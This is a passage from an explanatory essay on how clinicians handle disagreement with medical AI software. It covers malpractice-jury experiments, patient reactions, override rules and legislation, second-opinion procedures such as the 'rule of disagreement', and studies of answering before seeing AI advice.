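A physician's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm. Suppose jurors would find against 60 per cent of physicians whose patients came to harm after they rejected the AI's advice, and 40 per cent of those who had followed it. These figures are hypothetical, because the ratings don't translate into verdicts. Rejecting the advice would still lower a physician's legal risk if it cut the chance of harm by more than a third. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer similarly advises doctors not to follow the AI if they strongly believe it is wrong.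 The incentive to agree matters most when a physician thinks the advice is somewhat worse than her own plan but not dangerous.

Liability may also matter more when there is no agreed standard of care. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. Guidelines leave the treatment to the doctor's discretion. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient closely. If the doctor gives the drug and the patient bleeds, the doctor can cite the system's advice in defense, but if the doctor waits and the clot proves fatal, the family's lawyer can use that advice against the doctor.

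This evidence all comes from one invented cancer case, and the participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury. Real cases are only beginning to appear. According to Sánchez, Sokol wrote in a September 2026 opinion article that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### When the software saw it and the radiologist didn't

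The problem is worse for radiologists, because the software's mark on a scan can be used as evidence against them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

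In every version of the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50 per cent did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent did when the AI had found it.

Knowing about the AI's errors made participants more favorable to the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

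In the earlier example of 4,000 scans, the software flagged 330 that the physician thought were normal, and it was right about only 45 of them. If she overruled every flag, she could be sued over those 45 misses. If she accepted every flag, 285 healthy people would have further tests. Those tests may be worthwhile when one flag in seven is correct. But she would still have a legal reason to order them if only one in a thousand were correct, since a miss could lead to a lawsuit and patients bear most of the burden of unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this criticism in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

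Bernstein, Baird and others then tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did so if she had also read it before seeing that result.

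The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The researchers didn't investigate why. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that a radiologist who had formed her own opinion was more entitled to keep it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect her when the AI misses the abnormality.

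### Patients who hear two opinions

A radiologist may also worry that patients will lose confidence in her. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. The lower-risk result was a 7 mm nodule with a 1 to 2 per cent chance of cancer and a recommendation for another scan in six months. The higher-risk result was a 9 mm nodule with a 5 to 15 per cent chance of cancer and a recommendation for more imaging immediately.

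| What the participant heard | Agreement with the radiologist (out of 6) | Chose the test she recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, lower risk | 4.57 | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI both found lower risk | 4.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist found higher risk than the AI | 4.63 | 64% |
| Radiologist found lower risk than the AI | 4.01 | 48% |

Disagreeing with the AI didn't in itself damage the radiologist's standing. If participants had simply trusted the AI more than her, they would also have rated her lower when she found a higher risk than it did. They seem to have favored whichever assessment put the risk higher. The experiment had no version in which two human radiologists disagreed, so the result may have little to do with AI. A patient who hears "probably benign" from one doctor and "suspicious" from another might also want the extra test.

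Participants' judgments of the radiologist also varied with their general attitudes to medicine. About 40 per cent preferred to do everything possible about a medical problem, and they were especially unhappy when she recommended less testing than the AI. The 19 per cent who preferred to do as little as necessary disliked it when she recommended more testing than the AI, but they didn't support her significantly more when she recommended less.

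Jurors and patients therefore both give a radiologist reason to agree when the software flags a scan. If she clears the scan, the patient may doubt her now and a jury may blame her later. She risks little with patients if she reports something the software missed. These pressures are therefore likely to push her away from a correct judgement mainly when the software has flagged a healthy patient's scan.

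### Permission to disagree

Hospital rules can make it harder to disagree with a computer, as Melissa Beebe said they did when she doubted a sepsis alert. A nurse can accept an alert with one click but may have to write a reason or call a superior to override it. MeriTalk quotes Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts as saying that some nurses can't override decision software without permission. He was describing what health workers had told him, so we can't tell from his account how common such rules are.

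These rules have some merit. An accurate system will be right in most disagreements, and having to write down a reason may stop a clinician from rejecting good advice on a whim. But the extra work also discourages clinicians who are busy or reluctant to phone a senior colleague at night from overriding the system, whether or not they are right. The record is also one-sided, because the hospital can review the reasons for every override but not the reasons a clinician gave up a correct judgement.

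Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, and says that "the system produced it" isn't a good enough reason. Sánchez endorses this advice, which would make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting one. But clinicians who have to justify every acceptance may soon start pasting in the same sentence.

Hospitals can count overrides, but the count is hard to interpret. Duke's staff cancelled 86 per cent of the old sepsis pop-ups, which could mean that the warnings were useless or that people had stopped reading them. A low override rate could mean that staff agree with the software or that they no longer override it when they disagree.

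In the 400-case example, two clinicians can have the same override rate but very different accuracy. A clinician who overrides the algorithm only in the 30 cases where she alone is right has an override rate of 7.5 per cent and is right in 97.5 per cent of cases. Another who overrides it 30 times and is wrong every time has the same override rate but is right in only 82.5 per cent. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out later whether the clinician or the algorithm was right.

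### What the rules require

Health authorities generally want a clinician to make the final decision. Lawton and colleagues report that the World Health Organization and NHS England endorse AI that supports clinicians' decisions over AI that replaces clinicians. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of them, as Madanay describes it, is to focus on how well the "human-AI team" performs. This guidance doesn't cover what happens to a physician who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong.

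The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse an output. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 14 covers what a person must be able to do, but a physician who can reverse an output may still be afraid to do so.

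A bill before the U.S. Congress addresses that fear. The *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would let clinicians override AI whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient. It would forbid employers to punish them for doing so, for example with dismissal, worse shifts or a bad performance review. Employers would also have to train clinicians in when to override AI and set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to review the policy every three months.

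The bill would also forbid employers from sharing data on how often an individual clinician overrides the software. But the ban wouldn't apply in malpractice cases, so a clinician who fears a lawsuit would still have reason to worry about her record of overrides.

California has passed a weaker law. From January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgement when they use AI, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 2575, although he praised its aims.

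The vetoed bill would have done more about liability sinks. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have banned retaliation against health workers for overriding AI or for complying with it. It would also have barred a company or hospital from arguing in court that it wasn't liable for harm because a health worker had failed to override its tool.

Other US rules protect clinicians from different uses of AI. The American Medical Association describes a Nebraska law that bars insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of an algorithm's output. This helps a doctor when an insurer's software rejects her treatment plan, but not when she disagrees with her own hospital's system.

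Nurses have also bargained over AI. More than 4,000 of them at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals approved a contract in February 2026 that limits the use of AI, according to HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won "guardrails" in a new contract later that year, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Limits on a hospital's use of AI don't necessarily protect a nurse who overrides a system the hospital is still allowed to use.

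### Whether a right to override would help

There is no direct evidence that a legal right to override changes what clinicians do. Such a right should help a nurse who knows an alert is wrong but fears her manager. It would be less help to a physician who fears a jury, and no help to a clinician who believes the wrong advice. Participants in the experiments on deference were free to reject the AI's advice and had no employer or lawsuit to fear, yet those in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

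Clinicians might also make poor use of the right to override an algorithm. If the clinician in the 400-case example overrode the algorithm in 40 of their 120 disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy would average 85 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if she always deferred. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were already rejecting far too much good advice, so encouraging them to override more often would probably have made their results worse.

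This is an objection to overriding without guidance, and the training in the Senate bill partly addresses it. To be useful, the training would have to cover how well the system has performed on particular kinds of patients, and clinicians would also need to know how often their own overrides had been right. A hospital could give each clinician that information privately, without passing it to the managers who decide her shifts and promotion.

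## When the second opinion comes from a machine

A clinician who is free to override an algorithm still has to decide whether she should. If she is unsure, she can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Some hospitals have begun to use software for checks that a colleague used to make. The physician forms a view, then compares it with the software's output. How well software can replace the colleague depends on what the colleague contributed.

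### What a colleague provides

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, sort second opinions by what prompts them. Patients ask for one to check a diagnosis or treatment plan. Physicians ask each other, usually informally, when they are unsure. Some cases automatically require one. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a second expert checks the first reading, because experts' readings vary a good deal and both false alarms and missed cancers can do serious harm.

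Kempt and Nagel think a physician giving a second opinion should take as much care as if the case were her own, no matter who asked for the opinion. She may agree with the first diagnosis, propose another, or say that the evidence doesn't yet support any diagnosis. If she worked without knowing the first diagnosis, her agreement is evidence that it was right. If she disagrees, the two physicians can compare reasons, and one of them may discover that she overlooked a test result. The physician in charge usually keeps the legal liability, but the two share moral responsibility for the diagnosis.

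Second opinions often change a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel cite a 2017 study by Van Such and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, which compared the referral diagnoses that primary care clinicians gave 286 patients with the patients' final diagnoses. The diagnoses matched in 12 per cent of cases. The clinic refined the original diagnosis in 66 per cent and reached a distinctly different one in 21 per cent. Kempt and Nagel also cite a 2014 review by Payne, Singh and Meyer of second opinions that patients had sought for themselves. Between 10 and 62 per cent of these led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis.

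These figures don't measure how often ordinary diagnoses are wrong, because clinicians refer patients who puzzle them and patients seek another opinion when they have doubts. The second doctor may also have newer test results, so some diagnoses change because of better evidence rather than a different judgment. The new diagnosis can be wrong too.

### What software can provide

If software reads a scan without ever receiving the physician's report, her mistake can't influence its answer, so in that sense it is independent of her. A chatbot is less independent, because she may type her own suspicion into the question and get it back as an answer.

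An independent check can catch many mistakes. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Half came from patients with a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The doctors first said whether they suspected one, then saw the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. When the pneumothorax was hard to see, they answered "no" 339 times, but they ordered a CT in 211 of those cases (62 per cent) after the software marked it.

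But the researchers used only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so a doctor who trusted it blindly would have done very well. About 30 per cent of the paired answers also came from combinations that could contradict each other, such as seeing a pneumothorax and then saying that the AI had made a CT unnecessary. The 62 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of how often doctors accept a correct second opinion, and it doesn't measure how they respond to a wrong one.

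A colleague can say why a shadow looks malignant, hear an objection and change her mind. It is harder to get reasons from software. Some methods list the features that most influenced a model's output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician then has to work out for herself why those features matter. Her own assumptions become part of the explanation, so it can't be an independent check on them.

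Kempt and Nagel wrote before clinicians had chatbots, which do offer reasons and answer objections. That weakens their claim, though perhaps not by much. The reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer, and the model may change a correct diagnosis just because the physician disputes it.

Image-reading software's explanations have so far added little. In Chanda and colleagues' (2024) study of melanoma diagnosis, dermatologists were wrong at first in 359 cases where the software was right. They stayed wrong in 170 of these cases when they saw only the software's answer, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation. The researchers published these counts in a reply to their critics.

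Software can't take responsibility. Its maker may be liable for a defect, but that is different from having someone who examined the patient's case and will answer for the conclusion.

### When both are wrong

One critic of the melanoma study was Rikard Rosenbacke, whose doctoral research at Copenhagen Business School was on how physicians work with AI. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for the errors that a physician and an AI system can make together. ("XAI" means AI that explains its answers.) These errors include false confirmation, in which the two agree on a wrong answer, and false conflict, in which wrong advice persuades the physician to give up a right answer, lowering judgement retained.

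False confirmation is more common when the system tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the clinician. The table compares the 400-case example, in which the clinician and the algorithm share 10 mistakes, with the version in which they share 30.

| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 270 | 290 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Total agreements | 280 | 320 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 3.6% | 9.4% |

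When the system's errors overlap with the clinician's, it agrees with her more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. She can't tell from her own experience which column applies to her, because the system usually agrees with her in both. A system that shares more of her mistakes will even look better to her, because it disagrees with her less often.

In the thesis that includes the article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) puts false confirmation at 5 to 30 per cent of all joint decisions. The top of this range can apply only to weak systems. False confirmation requires both parties to be wrong, so an algorithm with 90 per cent accuracy can falsely confirm at most 10 per cent of decisions.

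For the thesis, eleven physicians made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI system's answer, and then with an explanation as well. False confirmations, in which the system agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis, made up more than two-thirds of all errors, and the physicians almost always accepted the system's agreement without question. The experiment was small, and false confirmations can make up a large share of errors even when they are rare. For example, a clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would make very few errors, all of them false confirmations.

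In a letter reprinted in the thesis, Rosenbacke and two co-authors also estimated how often the software and the dermatologists in the melanoma study were both wrong. They multiplied the software's error rate of 19.6 per cent by the dermatologists' 33.8 per cent and got 6.6 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the dermatologists also tended to misjudge the lesions that the software misclassified, the true figure could be as high as 19.6 per cent.

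The letter also reports false conflict. The 15 best dermatologists were right in 87.3 per cent of cases on their own and in 77.1 per cent with the software. The researchers' reply confirms a decline, from 26 wrong diagnoses among the best performers to 38. Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with AI, however. Rosenbacke and his co-authors picked these dermatologists because they had scored well the first time, and some of them had probably been lucky, so we would expect their scores to fall in a second round even without advice.

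The Spanish primary care experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues gives more direct evidence of shared mistakes. When the doctors couldn't see the AI assistant's suggestions, they still gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of 120 consultations, or about 16 per cent. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely match, because there are many possible wrong diagnoses. But the assistant was listening to the doctor's conversation with the patient, so if the doctor failed to ask an important question, neither had the answer. Software that relies on evidence the doctor has gathered is less independent than it appears, even if it isn't given the doctor's opinion.

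In interviews reported in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids felt surer of plans they had already made when the AI's information agreed with them. One said that it gave "a little reassurance". That is reasonable, as long as she doesn't treat agreement as proof. In the 400-case example, agreement raises the chance that the clinician is right from 75 per cent to 96 if errors are independent, and to 91 if they overlap.

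### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel accept that software can give accurate answers but can't give reasons or take responsibility, and they look for a way to use it anyway. They begin with second opinions between physicians. The physician in charge is justified in going ahead if a colleague agrees with her, but she has to justify her final decision if the colleague disagrees, because someone with similar training has reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

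Two physicians can meet this demand by exchanging reasons. One may convince the other, or they may realise that they need another test. A physician can't do this with an AI system. She can't find out what it detected that she didn't, and her arguments can't change its answer. She can't explain where its diagnosis went wrong if she rejects it, or why it is right if she adopts it. If she adopts it, she also bears the responsibility alone.

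Kempt and Nagel propose what they call the rule of disagreement. When an AI diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, this "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". When the two diagnoses match, the physician can proceed.

They defend it with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the first physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The analogy is persuasive about responsibility, but most of us would also want her to take the opinion seriously, and if there were nobody else to ask, following it might be the best thing she could do for the patient. Kempt and Nagel allow something similar for places without doctors, where they think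 the need for any diagnosis outweighs worries about responsibility.

The rule also needs a definition of contradiction. In full, it applies to any AI diagnosis that contradicts the physician's, but elsewhere Kempt and Nagel say that a second physician is necessary when the two opinions are too far apart. The difference in wording doesn't matter for a yes/no question. But if the physician puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent and the system estimates 40, someone needs to have decided in advance whether that gap counts as a contradiction.

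Kempt and Nagel themselves warn, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about the article, that a physician could look at the system's diagnosis first and then work backwards to one of her own that fits it. The rule would then never apply, since there would be no disagreement to resolve. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered her diagnosis, and they appeal to professional ethics. The software is more promising, because a physician who is influenced by an answer on the screen may honestly believe that she would have reached it anyway.

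### Whether agreement settles the matter

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute the first step of the argument. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has doubts, and in their view she needs to justify relying on agreement as much as on disagreement. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence. They can tell whether they really agree only by comparing their reasoning, which a physician can't do with an opaque system.

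Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement with the software calls for another physician, agreement does too. The hospital would need a second physician for every case, and the software would make diagnosis slower instead of faster. They consider this a possible reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues read them as recommending a second human opinion every time and call that impractical, but the passage makes more sense as an objection to the rule than as a proposal.

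Rosenbacke and colleagues call the rule "clinically hazardous" because it lets every false confirmation through. It does, but it is still much safer than no second opinion. Suppose the second physician in the 400-case example is as accurate as the first, at 75 per cent, and everyone's errors are independent. Working alone, the first physician makes 100 mistakes. Under the rule, 10 false confirmations remain and the second physician settles 30 of the 120 disagreements wrongly, which makes 40 mistakes in all.

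A machine's second opinion could still be hazardous if it replaced something better. But when two equally good physicians agree, they are more likely to both be wrong than a physician and the algorithm are. If each physician is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 250 of 400 cases and are both wrong in 25, so 10 per cent of their agreements are false confirmations, compared with 3.6 per cent for the physician and the algorithm. A human colleague has to make up the difference by discussing the case.

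Checking every agreement would also create a lot of extra work. If the second physician reviewed the 280 cases in which the first physician and the algorithm agreed, she would correctly object to 7 or 8 of the 10 wrong answers, but she would also wrongly object to about 68 of the 270 right ones. Someone would have to sort through her objections, and nine out of ten would be mistaken.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the physician in charge decide whether to call a colleague based on how uncertain the case is, how much is at stake and whether the patient wants another opinion, regardless of whether the software's answer matches hers. This is sensible, but it relies on her noticing that a case is uncertain, and a matching answer from the software may stop her from noticing. They also propose a pop-up reminder that an AI confirmation can be wrong. Nobody had tested such a reminder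 when they wrote, and a clinician who sees it on every case may soon stop reading it.

Kempt and Nagel contrast software with a colleague who exchanges reasons, but many second opinions arrive as a short written report, and a busy physician may just check whether the conclusion matches hers. Kempt and Nagel admit that informal consultations are hard to distinguish from advice. If physicians seldom compare their reasoning in practice, software's inability to do so matters less, though a physician who consults it would still have nobody to share responsibility with.

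### Two people and a machine

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure close to the rule of disagreement. A person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they don't, a second person's answer decides. The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. They applied the procedure to answers that people had given without AI, then compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice before making a final choice. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy.

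In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often the final answer was right in those cases.

| How the disagreement ends | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
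| A second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answer. This helped when they were right, but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice they disagreed with. A second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI far more often when it was right.

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person kept the correct answer 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the first person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right more often than the first person when they disagreed. In 100 cases, the second person would settle about 21 disagreements correctly and the first person about 17 or 18. Referring disagreements to a second person can therefore raise accuracy while overturning more of the first person's correct judgements,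 so a hospital that wants to protect its physicians' correct judgements shouldn't assume that bringing in a colleague will do it.

A result below 50 per cent also suggests that cases that misled the AI often misled people too. The published figures imply that the first person was right in about 69 per cent of all cases. If the second person were equally good and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to human ones, she should have rejected about 69 per cent of the wrong AI answers. The figures also imply that the first person and the AI were both wrong in about 10 per cent of all cases, and the procedure accepted every one of those answers.

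The value of a human second opinion depends heavily on who gives it. When Berger and colleagues paired someone of middling ability with a strong performer, accuracy was about 10 points higher than with AI advice, but with a weak performer it was about 3 points lower. Kempt and Nagel's rule calls only for "another physician", which on a night shift may mean whoever is available.

The comparison slightly favours the procedure, since it uses a second person's time in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while people who received advice had no second person to help them. It also leaves out what Kempt and Nagel valued most about a second physician, because the second person in these calculations only cast a vote. A colleague who heard the first physician's reasons might help her keep more of her correct judgements, or might give in to her when she was wrong.

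### A small clot and a history of bleeding

All of these calculations concern questions with a right answer. Pozzi and colleagues use a treatment decision to show how much this leaves out. Their patient, the 75-year-old whose doctor could be sued whichever treatment she chose, arrives with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. Up to 30 per cent of people with an untreated acute embolism die, but studies suggest that very small clots may not always need treatment. This patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease, so blood thinners are riskier than usual.

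PE-TER, a fictional system, has been in routine use for five years and performs about as well as clinicians. Its diagnosis of a patient matches that of Dr Parker, an experienced doctor. It recommends a full dose of a drug, but she would give none and monitor the patient closely.

If she defers, the patient gets the treatment that worked best for similar people in PE-TER's data. But the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners, and she can see that the patient is stable. PE-TER may have neither fact. Its good record also matters less here, because we can't score a treatment recommendation as right or wrong the way we can a diagnosis.

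Dr Parker could overrule PE-TER. Many guidelines require that clinicians be able to do this, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines don't specify when they should. If she just dismisses the recommendation, she misses the chance to ask whether doing nothing is too risky. As an example from outside medicine, Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously hurt after staff overruled a computerised safety system. Taking PE-TER's recommendation seriously might lead Dr Parker to a short course of blood thinners, which carries less risk of bleeding than the full dose.

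That compromise is reasonable, but a middle option isn't always safe. If the clot is dangerous, a short course may protect the patient too little, and if it is harmless, the patient risks bleeding for no benefit. Dr Parker would need a medical reason to choose the middle option, beyond its being between the other two.

We can extend the rule of disagreement from diagnosis to treatment, in which case Dr Parker would ask a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues object that an embolism has to be treated promptly, and that her colleague might recommend a third treatment. The first objection is weak for this patient. Dr Parker is prepared to leave the clot untreated and watch, so she can hardly think a short phone call would be dangerous. The second is stronger, because the rule gives no guidance for when three opinions recommend three different treatments.

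Pozzi and colleagues think that deferring, overruling and asking a colleague all rest on the mistaken assumption that someone's authority has to end the disagreement. They would first ask what the disagreement is about. Dr Parker may have evidence that PE-TER lacks, such as how the patient looks. In that case she should put its recommendation in context, and she may need more information before deciding.

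PE-TER and Dr Parker may also weigh the same evidence differently. Both might account for the old bleeding and still disagree, because there is no agreed figure for how much bleeding risk is acceptable to prevent another clot. Choosing the more cautious option would not settle the disagreement, because that is PE-TER's full dose if the main fear is the clot and Dr Parker's monitoring if it is a bleed.

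Which of these fears should count for more depends partly on values, and a patient who has had a frightening bleed may answer differently from one whose brother died of an embolism. Neither the doctor's experience nor the system's data can settle that. Even though Dr Parker and PE-TER agree about the diagnosis, the patient needs to know that there is a clot and that the options carry different risks.

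Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern all disagreements, since their sources differ so much and both parties may be wrong or both partly right. They add that disagreement can be useful because it shows that a case is uncertain and gives the physician a reason to be careful.

### Ten minutes to decide

In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and would send the patient home with a follow-up appointment. The software reports a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admission. The physician has to admit the patient or send them home, even if the disagreement is never resolved. Pozzi and Jongsma ask how we can tell which disagreements need resolving but leave the question open, so a busy physician may not find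 the paper much help.

Without a protocol, physicians will still follow some rule, though perhaps not a good one. A tired physician may do whatever is easiest to defend in court or takes the fewest clicks, which, as we have seen, often means agreeing with the software. Two physicians on the same ward may also treat identical patients differently just because their temperaments differ.

Sorting disagreements by their source is also difficult in practice. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of evidence a system uses, the harder it is for the physician to see what it gave weight to. Dr Parker may be unable to tell whether PE-TER did not factor in the old bleeding, or did and still rated the clot as more dangerous. But she can find out what information the system receives, and a hospital could display that next to every recommendation.

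Their conclusion is convincing against any rule that fixes in advance whose answer wins. It is less convincing against a rule that fixes what the physician checks. From the sources of disagreement that Pozzi and colleagues describe, we can put together a short routine for Dr Parker:

1. Check whether she knows something important that the system doesn't. If she can enter it, she should run the system again.
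2. If they have the same information, ask a colleague who knows this kind of case how much weight the disputed fact deserves.
3. If the answer depends on which risk is worse, ask the patient.
4. If time runs out, choose the option that leaves the most room to correct a mistake.

The first check takes a minute or two. For this patient, a useful question is whether the people in PE-TER's comparison group had also bled before. Pozzi and colleagues describe the group as stable and generally healthy, which doesn't sound like a patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If the comparison is poor, she has a specific reason to reject the recommendation and can write it down.

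The last step gives different results for the two patients. Dr Parker can't undo a serious bleed, but she can start a blood thinner later if the clot grows, provided that staff watch the patient closely. For the patient with chest symptoms, an unnecessary night in hospital is a smaller mistake than sending home someone who is having a heart attack, so the physician should probably order the cardiac tests even if she still suspects a stomach problem. She would be allowing for the possibility that the software is right without accepting its diagnosis.

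A routine like this would send some patients for tests they don't need, and if the software raises many false alarms, a hospital would have to limit the final step to alarms above a certain probability. The routine also starts only when there is a disagreement, so it doesn't address false confirmation unless physicians also apply the first check to some agreements, perhaps those where a mistake would be most serious. No one has tested whether it would lead to better decisions than physicians' own discretion.

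Pozzi and Jongsma also ask whether patients should hear about the disagreement. If it is about values, they have to hear about the choice, because it is theirs to make, though Dr Parker could explain the two risks without saying which option the computer recommended. One reason to leave that out is that a patient who learns that the computer recommended the stronger treatment may stop weighing the risks. In Madanay's experiment, people told of a disagreement over a lung scan tended to favour whichever assessment gave the higher risk. But a patient who asks whether everyone agreed should get a truthful answer.

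## Procedures that change when and how the clinician sees the advice

Dr Parker can disagree with the software only if she has formed her own opinion, which is one reason to have her answer first, as Kempt and Nagel suggested. Answering first is a structured disagreement procedure, a fixed step that brings out, records or settles a difference of opinion before anyone decides. A hospital could also delay the advice, give it only on request, show it beside the clinician's own answer, replace the verdict with arguments, or add a reliability rating.

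*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses designs that deliberately add friction (extra effort for the user) to stop people relying on AI without thinking. Friction might help clinicians keep a correct judgement when the advice is wrong, but this won't necessarily make them more accurate overall, because they may also resist good advice.

### Waiting, asking or answering first

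In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the clinician reason it through, such as a checklist or a pause to rule out another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 members of the American public looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained a swap, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

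Each participant tried two randomly chosen versions of the task. Some versions had no AI or showed the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

1. The participant made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change them.
2. The participant waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image, and then saw the suggestion.
3. The participant saw the suggestion only after clicking a button to ask for it.

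| Share of answers with the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues don't report judgement retained, the share of correct judgements that people keep when the AI is wrong. Nobody could measure it directly for immediate advice, because asking people for an answer first would change the procedure. But we can estimate it from the answers people gave without AI, which were right about the ingredient in 49 per cent of the questions on which the AI was wrong. If wrong suggestions never led anyone to a right answer, people kept about 8 of every 49 correct judgements (16 per cent) when they saw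 the advice immediately, and about 27 of 49 (55 per cent) in the forcing designs.

Despite that large improvement, overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that on questions where the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 per cent with immediate advice to 67 per cent with forcing. This fall is uncertain, but it would explain the small overall change. Good suggestions were three times as common as bad ones, so a small loss of accuracy on them could cancel most of the large gain on bad suggestions.

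The participants also filled in a short questionnaire on how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy it more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do well. But both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for this worry comes from the harder second choice.

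A doctor has far more relevant knowledge than someone guessing at carbohydrates, and more reason to care about the answer. Experts may also have fixed habits that make them treat late advice differently.

### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides healthcare for pets. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then clicked a button to see the AI's and could revise their answers.

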